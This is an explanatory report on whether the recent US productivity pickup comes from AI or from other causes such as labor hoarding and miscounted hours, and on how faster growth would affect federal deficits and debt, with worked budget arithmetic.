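The San Francisco Fed has also estimated the odds that a lasting boom has begun, in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026). Its model assumes that productivity growth alternates between long periods of fast and slow growth, called regimes, with random noise in every quarter. Using data through the end of 2025, the model estimated the probability that the economy was in a fast regime at 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on adjusted TFP.

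The May analysis is cautiously optimistic because labor productivity and TFP also diverged in the 1990s. Labor productivity pulled ahead from about mid-1996 as companies bought computers, and the broader gains became clear later. When the San Francisco Fed's economists reran the model using only data through 1997, the probabilities rose but did not reach certainty, and the signal from labor productivity was again stronger. Economists in 1997 had even less information, because statisticians had not yet revised the data.

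Luck compares the present with 2009 rather than the late 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, output grew more slowly and productivity rose because firms cut hours. Luck also rejects a comparison with the early years of office computers. From 1987 to 1995, output grew about 3 percent a year and productivity about 1.5 percent, but hours were still rising, whereas Luck says they are now falling.

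The BLS figures show hours growing slowly rather than falling, by 0.2 percent over the past year and 0.4 percent a year since 2019. The comparison with 2009 is also flawed. Unemployment reached 10 percent that year because employers had laid off millions of people they no longer needed, but it was 4.1 percent in July 2026 and has stayed near that level since late 2024. Employers are adding few workers partly because few new workers are available. With so little growth in the labor force, even a productivity boom as strong as the one in the 1990s would produce slower output growth than it did then.

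Adjusted TFP is a better reason to doubt the comparison with the 1990s. It has grown about a third as fast since 2023 as it did from 1996 to 2004, and it has weakened since the May analysis. The model's 21 percent would probably be lower with data through mid-2026, though the strong third quarter could raise it again.

### Did firms shed surplus workers?

Luck attributes the pickup to labor hoarding. In 2020 and 2021, many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to rebound sooner than it did. From 2022 on, they reduced the surplus. Output per hour rose because hours worked grew more slowly, and it would have risen even without new technology.

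Besides the comparison with past booms, the paper tests this in two other ways. One is growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contributions of labor, capital and TFP. Annual growth in labor input is about 1.3 percentage points lower than it was from 2013 to 2019, while output growth has barely changed. Growth in capital has slowed too, which Luck thinks is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labor-saving technology. The slowdown in labor is large enough to explain the entire pickup in measured TFP, leaving a slightly negative remainder for technology.

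This accounting can't show why firms needed fewer hours, as Luck partly concedes, because a company can produce the same output with less labor either by cutting surplus staff or by replacing staff with software. The slowdown in capital growth is also weaker evidence than it seems, because productivity depends on capital per hour. If growth in capital slowed from 3.5 to 3.0 percent a year while growth in hours slowed from 1.7 to 0.4 percent, capital per hour would grow 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8. With a weight of 0.3 on capital, this would add about a quarter of a point to growth in output per hour. Luck's finding that capital grew more slowly is therefore compatible with Li's finding that capital made a larger contribution.

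The comparison across industries is the most informative of the three. Luck compares how much each industry over-retained, or hoarded, workers through 2021 with how sharply growth in its hours slowed afterward. Hours growth slowed the most in the industries that had hoarded the most, and the relationship is statistically significant. None of the six measures of AI exposure he tests, including one built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicts which industries' hours growth slowed or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. When he puts hoarding and each AI measure into the same regression, only hoarding matters.

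The result is good evidence against a large effect from AI by 2024, and Luck claims no more than that about AI. It is weaker evidence that hoarding explains the national figures. If the hours recorded for 2021 are too high in some industry, that industry will appear to have hoarded labor and to slow afterward, so measurement error alone could produce part of the relationship. The industry data stop at 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI use. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* now includes 2025, so someone could repeat the test.

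The size and length of the pickup are harder to reconcile with hoarding. Output per hour has grown about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than it did from 2013 to 2019, which adds up to about 4 percent since the end of 2022. For hoarding to explain all of it, firms would have had to enter 2023 with about 4 percent more hours than they needed and still be working off the surplus in late 2026. Hoarding may account for much of the pickup in 2023 and 2024, but it is a less convincing explanation for the latest year.

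### Missing workers and miscounted hours

Changes in who works can also raise average productivity without making any individual worker more productive, though the effect stops when the mix of workers stops changing. *The Economist*'s *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. A sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect. Li's figures are consistent with this. Output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. Investment and utilization together contributed 1.3 points and adjusted TFP 0.7, which leaves about 0.5 for changes in workers' skill and experience.

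Some of the measured productivity growth may not be real. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, from a British research network, describes how BLS could be undercounting hours worked. Many businesses include unauthorized immigrants in the headcount they report to BLS but leave them out of their reports to state unemployment insurance offices, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS uses those state records to correct its survey once a year. If the number of workers missing from the records has grown, the correction removes people who are still at work, and output per hour looks higher than it is.

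In March 2026, BLS revised hours down for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with a gain in the fourth quarter, the revision raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The revision may have been correct. But if BLS were missing one million workers out of about 159 million jobs, it would overstate output per hour by roughly 0.6 percent. If that gap had opened over two years, it would add 0.3 percentage point to measured productivity growth each year.

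### How much AI could have contributed

Carollo and colleagues, economists on the Federal Reserve staff, looked for AI's effects across the whole economy. They found the clearest effect in investment, where spending on data centers and the chips inside them has risen sharply. Memory chips and other data center inputs have also become more expensive, enough to raise overall inflation. Companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. The effects on jobs are small and mixed, and mainly concern people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations.

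They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects. They classify AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving, and they think most of the transition lies ahead.

A rough calculation also suggests that AI explains little of the pickup. A tracker by Alex Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues, which *The Economist* cites, found that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. If, for illustration, these workers used AI for 5 percent of their hours and saved a quarter of that time, output per hour would rise by 0.41 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.5 percent in total, compared with the 4 percent that the pickup has added. If they used AI for 15 percent of their hours, the gain would be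 about 1.5 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on how much they use it.

Surveys suggest that this intensity is still low. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for the Atlanta and Richmond Feds and found that adoption is common but shallow. Executives report productivity gains and expect larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains came mostly from new products and extra demand rather than cutting costs.

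The evidence by industry is mixed. Census surveys show the highest AI adoption in professional services, information, finance and education. Li found that, between 2006–2019 and 2024–2025, the contribution to productivity growth from professional services rose more than any other industry's, but the contributions from information, finance and education did not rise. But the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per hour in information has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. These findings can both be true because they cover different periods and use different measures.

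The official accounts do not report AI separately, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated its effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs, but the result is sensitive to their assumptions about timing.

### How data centers enter GDP

Spending on AI can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using it. GDP adds up what the country spends on final goods and services and then subtracts imports:

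GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a modern data center rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself accounts for about two-thirds of that, or $3 million. If the rack is imported, investment rises by $4.5 million, imports rise by $3 million and GDP rises by $1.5 million. Subtracting imports only removes the $3 million of foreign-made equipment counted in investment, so buying the rack doesn't reduce GDP.

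Most of this hardware is imported. American companies design the chips, but Asian factories make them, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. Server imports almost doubled in the first nine months of 2025, and Mexico and Vietnam were major suppliers. The table gives annualized growth in percent and contributions to GDP growth in percentage points.

| 2025 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
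| Growth in investment in information equipment and software | 36 | 20 | 5 |
| Growth in imports of computers and related equipment | 236 | 47 | 24 |
| Contribution of tech investment, net of tech imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Tech investment contributed more than 1 point to growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that its net contribution was around 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months, although the rounded figures in the table give closer to 15 percent. This is a large share for spending that is about 4 percent of GDP, but much less than many commentators claimed. The Council of Economic Advisers credited AI investment with 1.3 points of growth in the first half of 2025, but the average for those two quarters is about 0.45 point after subtracting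 imports. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because statisticians may record some servers as everyday supplies instead of investment.

A finished data center also adds to GDP by selling computing. When a household subscribes to a chatbot or a foreign company rents American servers, the sale counts directly toward GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used rack can earn between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, so the yearly sales of new data centers could soon match what companies spent building them. Few people work in a data center, so these sales also raise output per hour, even if the customers become no more productive.

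When another business buys the computing, GDP doesn't count the sale separately, because the cost is already included in the price of what that business sells. If an insurer pays an AI company $1 million a year to process claims, saves $1 million in wages and has the same sales as before, its contribution to GDP falls by $1 million and the AI company's rises by $1 million. Total GDP is unchanged but takes fewer hours to produce, so productivity rises. An analyst who measures productivity using each industry's contribution to GDP would find most of this gain in the information sector and little in insurance. This may be one reason the gains look large in information and tests across industries find little elsewhere.

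### The productivity J-curve

Some gains may also be under way that the weak TFP data don't show. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff, rewrite software and reorganize work. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) expects AI to need this kind of investment and describes AI's small effect on national productivity so far as unsurprising. The national accounts include the hours people spend on this work but mostly don't count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped path, dipping at first and later rising faster than true productivity.

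A firm with 100 employees, each producing one unit a year, might assign four of them to spend two years redesigning the work around AI.

| Year | Staff on redesign | Gain in output per producing worker | Measured output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | none | 96.0 | −4.0 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 3 percent | 98.9 | +3.0 percent |
| 3 | 0 | 6 percent | 106.0 | +7.2 percent |

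The firm ends up 6 percent more productive. In year 1 the data show a decline, although the firm is building something valuable, and in year 3 they show a boom, although over half of the jump comes from four people returning to their normal jobs. The same reasoning gives an approximate formula for TFP:

measured growth ≈ true growth − (s × i) + (c × k)

- s is unmeasured investment as a share of output.
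- i is how much faster that investment grows than output.
- c is the share of income that the resulting know-how earns.
- k is how much faster the stock of know-how grows than other inputs.

Early in a boom, investment in know-how is large and the existing stock of it is small, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, that investment levels off while the accumulated know-how keeps raising output, so measured growth is too high.

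The J-curve was one explanation in an earlier debate about why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) list competing explanations, including Robert Gordon's view that computers had provided a one-time gain that had ended, and the view that good ideas have become harder to find. If either is right, weak TFP growth reflects a real slowdown rather than a J-curve.

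The J-curve could conceal half a point of true TFP growth from AI only if unmeasured investment rose by half a percent of output every year. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, that is about $160 billion more each year than the year before, or nearly $500 billion a year after three years. By comparison, Carpinelli and colleagues put the large tech companies' capital spending at $300 billion to $350 billion in 2025. Unmeasured reorganization on the scale required is hard to reconcile with surveys in which most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A smaller hidden gain, perhaps one or two tenths of a point, is plausible.

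### What would tell the explanations apart

A July 2026 Federal Reserve note proposes tracking whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or begin to appear in the labor market and national productivity. According to the note, financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, but data on output and jobs show limited signs of a broad change.

| Explanation | Output per hour | Utilization-adjusted TFP | Other evidence to expect |
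|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from using AI | Keeps growing faster than before 2020 | Rises and stays higher | Larger gains where people use AI most |
| Investment in data centers and equipment | Grows quickly while spending stays high | Changes little | Slower growth after investment falls |
| Busier workers and machines | Rises, then gives back the gain | Changes little | A shorter workweek when demand weakens |
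| Release of hoarded workers | Rises once, then returns to its old pace | Changes little if the adjustment works | Gains fade as the surplus runs out |
| Undercounted hours | Falls after revisions | Falls after revisions | Upward revisions to hours |
| Productivity J-curve | Weaker now, much faster later | Weak or negative now, strong later | Heavy spending on retraining and redesign |

Labor's share of output has attracted attention but is a less useful test. It fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect a fall if AI or other capital is replacing workers, but also if firms are shedding staff they had hoarded, because they then pay less in wages for the same output.

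Adjusted TFP over several years is the best evidence for distinguishing between the explanations, and a single quarter provides very little evidence. The San Francisco Fed's August update ends with the second quarter, so it doesn't show how much of the jump to 4.9 percent came from utilization. The level of adjusted TFP fell about 1.1 percent in the first half of 2026, and it would have to grow at an annual rate of more than 4 percent in the third quarter just to return to its level at the end of 2025.

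## What faster growth does to the federal budget

If the recent pickup in productivity lasts, the federal budget will improve, because the Treasury will collect more tax while much federal spending stays the same. An extra 0.1 percentage point of growth a year reduces deficits by about 1 percent over ten years. Growth at the White House's 3.0 percent could hold federal debt close to its present size relative to GDP, but only if interest rates and federal spending don't rise with the economy. If both do, debt reaches about 121 percent of GDP in 2036, the same as with growth of 1.8 percent.

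### How growth reaches the budget

When businesses produce more per hour, wages and profits rise, and tax revenue rises with them almost at once. Income tax brackets rise with prices but not with real incomes, so people also pay a slightly larger share of their income in tax as the country gets richer. Using CBO's analysis, Dynan and colleagues find that this extra gain is small, because another 0.5 percentage point of TFP growth a year would raise revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP after thirty years.

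Social Security spending responds slowly to faster growth. The law bases a new retiree's benefit on past earnings, scaled up for growth in average wages, and after that raises the benefit only with prices. If productivity jumps in 2028, someone who retired in 2020 gets nothing extra, while a worker who is 40 at the time of the jump will collect a larger benefit in the 2050s.

Health programs and annual appropriations also lag, partly because of how CBO projects them. In its faster-growth scenarios, CBO leaves Medicare spending unchanged for ten years, then lets spending per beneficiary rise with GDP per person. Growth also lifts some families out of poverty, so fewer qualify for Medicaid. In the first decade of CBO's long-term projections, annual appropriations for defense, research and other programs grow only with inflation.

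Faster growth raises GDP without changing the dollars the government already owes, so existing debt shrinks relative to GDP. But interest rates tend to rise when productivity grows faster, because businesses want to borrow more to invest. The Treasury then pays more interest on new debt, including the bonds it issues to replace maturing ones.

Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 percentage point of TFP growth a year would lower federal debt thirty years from now by 39 percent of GDP. CBO projects that debt will rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over that period, so the extra growth would prevent about half the increase.

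| Source of the improvement | Reduction in debt after thirty years, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Noninterest spending falls relative to GDP | 30 |
| Revenue rises relative to GDP | 2 |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, less the cost of higher interest rates | 7 |
| Total | 39 |

Faster growth brings the Treasury far more revenue in dollars, and the budget improves because spending doesn't rise to match. Revenue looks unimportant in the table because the table measures everything relative to GDP, and revenue mostly grows in line with GDP. Dynan and colleagues follow CBO in assuming that interest rates rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If rates didn't change, debt would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP.

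### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

CBO regularly estimates how its budget projections would change if the economy performed differently. Four scenarios in CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) assume slower productivity growth, slower labor force growth, higher interest rates or higher inflation, in each case by 0.1 percentage point a year. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036, which total $24.4 trillion in the baseline. Productivity growth 0.1 point lower each year would therefore raise ten-year deficits by between 0.7 and 1.6 percent.

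Two other estimates fall within CBO's range. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) estimates $220 billion for 0.1 point of GDP growth, which would also lower debt in 2036 by 1.6 percent of GDP. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of Luck's CSIS paper, gives about $300 billion for 0.1 point of labor productivity growth.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If growth were 0.1 percentage point a year slower, total output over ten years would be about $2.3 trillion lower. Federal revenue averages about 17.6 percent of GDP in CBO's baseline, so the Treasury would collect about $400 billion less. Lower interest rates would offset some of that loss, which probably explains why the other estimates are smaller.

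The White House expects growth 1.2 percentage points a year above CBO's projection. At $220 billion for each tenth of a percentage point, the faster growth would reduce deficits by about $2.6 trillion over ten years, or a ninth of the projected total. It would also make GDP 12 percent larger in 2036, which would further lower the debt-to-GDP ratio. Dividing CBO's projected debt of $56.2 trillion by the larger GDP lowers the ratio from 120 to 107 percent, and subtracting the $2.6 trillion from the debt brings it to 102 percent.

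A tenth-of-a-point change in interest rates affects the deficit more than the same change in growth. EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026) reports CBO's estimate that rates 1.5 points above the baseline through 2036 would add $6 trillion to deficits. That is $400 billion for each tenth of a point, nearly twice what CRFB expects a tenth of a point of growth to save.

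By these estimates, the lower AI forecasts would change the budget little. Gaudette and Moller applied Arnon's path for AI and productivity, which averages about 0.15 percentage point of TFP growth a year to 2035, to CBO's estimates. That growth would be worth roughly $330 billion to $450 billion over ten years, but CBO's baseline already includes most of that gain.

### The debt equation

The debt-to-GDP ratio depends on a race between interest and growth, plus whatever the government borrows for other purposes:

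change in the ratio ≈ (r − g) × d + p

- r is the average interest rate on federal debt.
- g is the growth rate of GDP. Both r and g must include inflation, or both must exclude it.
- d is the debt-to-GDP ratio at the start of the year.
- p is the primary deficit, which excludes interest, as a share of GDP.

Suppose a country owes one year's GDP, pays 4 percent interest and balances the rest of its budget. If GDP also grows 4 percent, debt and GDP both rise from 100 to 104, and the ratio of debt to GDP stays at 100 percent. If GDP grows 6 percent, the ratio falls to 104 ÷ 106, or about 98 percent.

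CBO projects a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion, or 6.1 percent of GDP, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), so GDP over those years adds up to about $400 trillion. CBO told the Senate in May that primary deficits account for $8.3 trillion of the total, or 2.1 percent of GDP. The other $16.1 trillion is interest on debt that averages about $44 trillion, so the average interest rate is about 3.7 percent. With real growth of 1.8 percent and inflation of about 2 percent, GDP grows 3.8 percent a year in current dollars.

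Starting from debt of 101 percent of GDP in 2026, the first year's change is:

(0.037 − 0.038) × 101 + 2.1 = 2.0 points

Over ten years the debt-to-GDP ratio reaches 121 percent, close to CBO's projection of 120 percent. In this projection the effects of interest and growth on the ratio nearly cancel out, so almost all of the increase comes from primary deficits.

With real growth of 3.0 percent, GDP grows 5.0 percent in current dollars:

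(0.037 − 0.050) × 101 + 2.1 = 0.8 points

At 3.0 percent growth, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises much more slowly than at 1.8 percent, reaching 108 percent in 2036. If the primary deficit averaged 3 percent of GDP instead of 2.1 percent, the ratio would reach 130 percent at 1.8 percent growth and 117 percent at 3.0 percent growth.

CBO calculated that if noninterest spending stayed at 18.3 percent of GDP, its average from 1970 to 2019, instead of the projected 19.7 percent, debt would be about 106 percent of GDP in 2036. Holding spending down by 1.4 percent of GDP would lower debt relative to GDP about as much as raising growth by 1.2 percentage points and leaving the primary deficit at 2.1 percent of GDP.

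If the primary deficit stays at 2.1 percent of GDP, spending grows as fast as the economy. If spending instead stayed at the dollar amounts in CBO's baseline, the primary deficit would disappear by 2036. Interest rates might also rise with growth. The table shows the debt-to-GDP ratio in 2036 with real growth of 3.0 percent under each combination of spending and interest rate assumptions.

| Federal noninterest spending | Average interest rate stays at 3.7 percent | Average interest rate rises to 4.9 percent |
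|---|---|---|
| Stays at the dollar amounts in CBO's baseline | 97 | 109 |
| Grows as fast as GDP | 108 | 121 |

The last column overstates the cost of higher rates, because the Treasury replaces its bonds gradually and the average rate would take years to rise by the full 1.2 points. The top row is closer to current law, and the bottom row to what Congress has usually done. CRFB's figure of 1.6 percent of GDP for each tenth of a point implies a ratio of about 103 percent at 3.0 percent growth, which falls between these cases.

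### How much growth would stabilize the debt

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." Ma reports that, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model, doing so would take growth of 3.5 to 4 percent a year for a decade. When CBO director Swagel was asked at the Minneapolis Fed conference how much growth would be needed, he warned against doing arithmetic on the fly, then estimated 5 to 6 percent.

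The debt equation shows what these answers assume. The ratio stays constant when:

g = r + p ÷ d

With CBO's average interest rate and primary deficit, GDP growth (g) has to be 3.7 + 2.1 ÷ 1.01 = 5.8 percent in current dollars, or about 3.8 percent after inflation. For each estimate, the table calculates the primary deficit that would make it correct. The calculation uses the interest rate Swagel specified for the first of these and CBO's average rate for the other two.

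| Estimate | Real growth needed | Growth in current dollars | Interest rate | Primary deficit that fits, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | 3.0 percent | 5.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 1.3 |
| Penn Wharton | 3.5–4 percent | 5.5–6 percent | 3.7 percent | 1.8–2.3 |
| Swagel | 5–6 percent | 7–8 percent | 4–5 percent | 3.0 |

Penn Wharton's range is consistent with CBO's ten-year average. Bessent's 3 percent requires a smaller primary deficit or an interest rate of about 2.9 percent. It differs from the middle of Swagel's range by 2.5 points. The higher interest rate accounts for 0.8 points of that difference and the larger deficit for 1.7.

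Swagel's assumptions are closer to current conditions than to the projected average for the next ten years. CBO now expects a deficit of $2.1 trillion in 2026. The primary deficit, which excludes interest, would be a little over 3 percent of GDP. Interest rates have also risen since February. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.2 percent on September 24, while CBO had assumed an average of 4.1 percent for the year. If yields stay there, the average rate on the debt will rise toward Swagel's range as new bonds replace maturing ones.

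However, the calculation holds the primary deficit constant, although several years of fast growth would shrink it. If spending stayed at the dollar amounts in the baseline, growth of about 2.8 percent would be enough to bring the ratio back to 101 percent by 2036. Even with an interest rate of 4.5 percent and an initial primary deficit of 3 percent, as in the middle of Swagel's range, growth of about 3.6 percent would be enough. Bessent's claim is therefore arithmetically possible, but it requires Congress to leave the extra revenue unspent and interest rates to stay near CBO's baseline.

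CRFB's estimates fall between Bessent's and Penn Wharton's. It calculates that growth of 3.3 percent a year would hold debt at 100 percent of GDP. Cutting the deficit to 3 percent of GDP by 2036 would take 4.4 percent growth, and balancing the budget would take 7.2 percent. If Congress made temporary tax and spending provisions permanent and some tariffs disappeared, the required growth rates would rise to 3.7, 5.0 and 7.8 percent.

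CRFB also translates the lowest figure into total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Stabilizing the debt would take TFP growth of about 2.5 percent a year for ten years. That growth has averaged 1.0 percent a year over the last two decades, and it averaged 1.9 percent in its fastest ten years since the Second World War, from 1959 to 1968.

Debt may also raise interest rates. Swagel's rule of thumb is that each additional percentage point in the debt-to-GDP ratio adds 0.015 point to long-term rates, so the 19-point increase that CBO projects by 2036 would add about 0.3 point. Faster growth would prevent most of that, offsetting about a quarter of a 1.2-point rise in rates. Higher rates also increase debt, which may push rates up further. In CBO's analysis for the Senate, rates that gradually climb to 1 point above the baseline bring debt to 222 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 percent,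 and leave the economy 3 percent smaller.

### Two studies of an AI boom

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), simulates the federal budget to 2036 under four kinds of AI boom. The first raises productivity across the whole economy, as past technologies did, the second disrupts the labor market, the third mainly improves health, and the fourth combines all three.

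The broad productivity boom, described as a once-in-a-generation event, cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036. This must be the saving in 2036 alone, since $2.2 trillion is 4.7 percent of CBO's projected GDP for that year. Spread over the decade, it would be about half a percent of GDP a year, far too little to cut the deficit by two-thirds.

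Harris and colleagues then estimate five side effects, which together could cancel more than half of the gain:

- Fewer people work, so they pay less tax and claim more income support.
- Income shifts from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- People live longer and collect Social Security and Medicare for more years.
- Interest rates rise, which adds about $60 billion to the cost of the debt.
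- Competition with other countries over AI raises defense spending by more than $350 billion over the decade.

The interest figure seems low. On debt of more than $50 trillion, $60 billion is a rise of only about 0.1 percentage point in the average rate. Dynan and colleagues assume that rates rise by about as much as TFP growth. If rates responded that strongly to a once-in-a-generation boom, the interest cost would be several times larger.

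The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, started from a survey of economists and AI experts. Its May study assumes that labor productivity grows 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.8 percent over the last decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports the results:

| Scenario | Debt in 2035, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI boom | 118 |
| AI boom with full employment | 100 |
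| AI boom, fewer people in the labor force, about $5,500 a year in aid for each displaced worker | 108 |
| AI boom, fewer people in the labor force, about $42,000 a year in aid for each displaced worker | 112 |

In Yale's scenario with full employment, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2, and the debt ratio stops rising. The assumed productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year doesn't look extreme, since output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew 2.4 percent over the past year, but the size of the debt reduction suggests that Yale applies the 2.5 percent to the whole economy. GDP would then grow about 2.8 percent a year, and by CRFB's rule of thumb, debt would be lower by about 16 percent of GDP, close to Yale's 18. If productivity grew that fast only in private business, GDP would grow about 2.2 percent a year and debt would be lower by 6 or 7 percent of GDP.

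### When people lose their jobs

Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, reads the Yale results as a choice between reducing the debt and helping displaced workers. The aid appears to add less to the debt than the lost work does. Raising aid from $5,500 to $42,000 a person adds 4 points to the debt ratio, so the first $5,500 probably adds less than 1. The ratio is 8 points higher in the low-aid scenario than with full employment, so about 7 of those points must come from having fewer people at work producing output and paying taxes.

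In the Brookings paper's disruptive scenarios, labor force participation falls 3 percent, leaving about 6 million fewer workers in 2036. Bove compares the drop to the one during the COVID-19 pandemic, except that this one would probably be permanent. Supporting 6 million people would cost between $33 billion and $250 billion a year at Yale's two levels of aid.

Dynan and colleagues reach a very different result because they assume that job losses don't reduce output. In one of their scenarios, AI puts about 3 million people out of work at any given time, more than the 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs the country lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. Other workers fill the gap by working longer hours or becoming more skilled, so GDP and the debt follow the same path as without the job losses. The researchers note that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP.

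The effect on the budget depends on whether AI does the work of the people it displaces or that work goes undone. If a bank replaces a thousand clerks with software, its output holds up and the Treasury can tax the profit. If the bank shrinks instead, the government loses that revenue as well as the tax on the clerks' wages.

Unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Someone whose occupation is disappearing may need much longer to find work or retrain, so Congress would face pressure to extend the payments. An extension would require a new law, and CBO's baseline leaves out the added cost.

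### When profits grow faster than wages

The federal government depends heavily on taxing wages. Individual income taxes have supplied 52 percent of federal revenue this fiscal year and corporate taxes around 6 percent, according to Bove. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much revenue the Treasury would lose if all of the income from an AI boom went to owners of capital:

1. New investment that earns an ordinary return pays a tax rate of about 10 percent, a rough average of CBO's estimates for equipment and buildings.
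2. Income from existing assets and unusually high profits pays about 28 percent, after the corporate tax of 21 percent and an effective capital gains tax of 9 percent.
3. If half of the new income is of each type, the average rate is 19 percent. Allowing for tax evasion lowers it to 15 percent.
4. Households in the top fifth of the income distribution pay an average of 25.9 percent on all their income, so the government collects 42 percent less on each extra dollar.

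They apply these rates to a boom that adds 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth and makes GDP 35 percent larger after thirty years. If the gains go entirely to capital, debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP. If wages and capital income both rise, debt is lower by 94 percent of GDP, which would put it below today's level. By 2056, the lower tax rate would cost the Treasury about 2.8 percent of GDP a year (0.35 × 10.9 ÷ 1.35), more than the primary deficit CBO projects for the next decade.

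Greater inequality among households, by contrast, helps the budget. Dynan and colleagues model a smaller boom that adds 0.5 point to TFP growth. If all the gains in wages and capital income go to the top fifth of households, debt falls by 49 percent of GDP instead of 39. Richer people pay higher tax rates, so the budget can improve while most families gain nothing. The boom with twice the growth helps the budget no more than this one, because all its gains go to capital.

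A July study from Yale's Budget Lab estimates that GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year with a falling labor share would raise federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected $2.2 trillion deficit, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Growth of 3.3 percent from 2026 would make GDP about 6 percent larger by 2030 than CBO projects. If revenue stayed at its usual 17.6 percent of GDP, that would bring in close to $400 billion, about twice the Yale figure. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* also describes the revenue gain as roughly half as large when income shifts to capital.

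The late 1990s are the main reason for optimism about taxes on capital. Revenue rose by 2.2 percent of GDP during the internet boom, about as much as today's projected primary deficit. Capital gains taxes contributed the most, and tax increases earlier in the decade also helped. But capital gains depend on stock prices, and Bove notes that the budget gains disappeared within a decade. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, argues that another boom of that size would still leave large deficits. CRFB's rule of thumb supports this, since an extra percentage point of growth a year would still leave debt at about 106 percent of GDP in 2036.

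### Longer lives, health care and defense

Better medicine would be one of AI's greatest benefits, but it would raise federal spending because more people would live to collect retirement benefits. Bove cites a system that warns hospitals when patients are at risk of sepsis, which researchers have associated with a 17 percent relative drop in deaths. The Brookings paper estimates that there could be 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036. Yale uses spending of about $42,000 a year per retiree for comparison, and at that rate their benefits would cost roughly $125 billion a year. CBO already expects the population aged 65 and over to grow by about 15 percent, or about 9 million people, over the decade, so the extra retirees would increase that growth by a third.

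The retirees, the aid for displaced workers, the interest and the defense spending add up to roughly $250 billion to $500 billion a year. Losing half of the $2.2 trillion saving in the Brookings paper would mean losing $1.1 trillion, so most of the loss must come from taxes, through the smaller workforce and the shift from wages to profits. Benefits will be larger in dollars by 2036, but probably not enough to change this.

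Health spending could rise or fall. AI could reduce administrative costs, which make up about a quarter of the cost of health programs. A Washington Examiner op-ed argues that productivity growth elsewhere in the economy would instead raise the price of health care and the demand for it, and that the extra federal spending would exceed the extra tax revenue. This is the Baumol effect applied to the budget. CBO's ten-year estimates omit it because they hold Medicare spending fixed.

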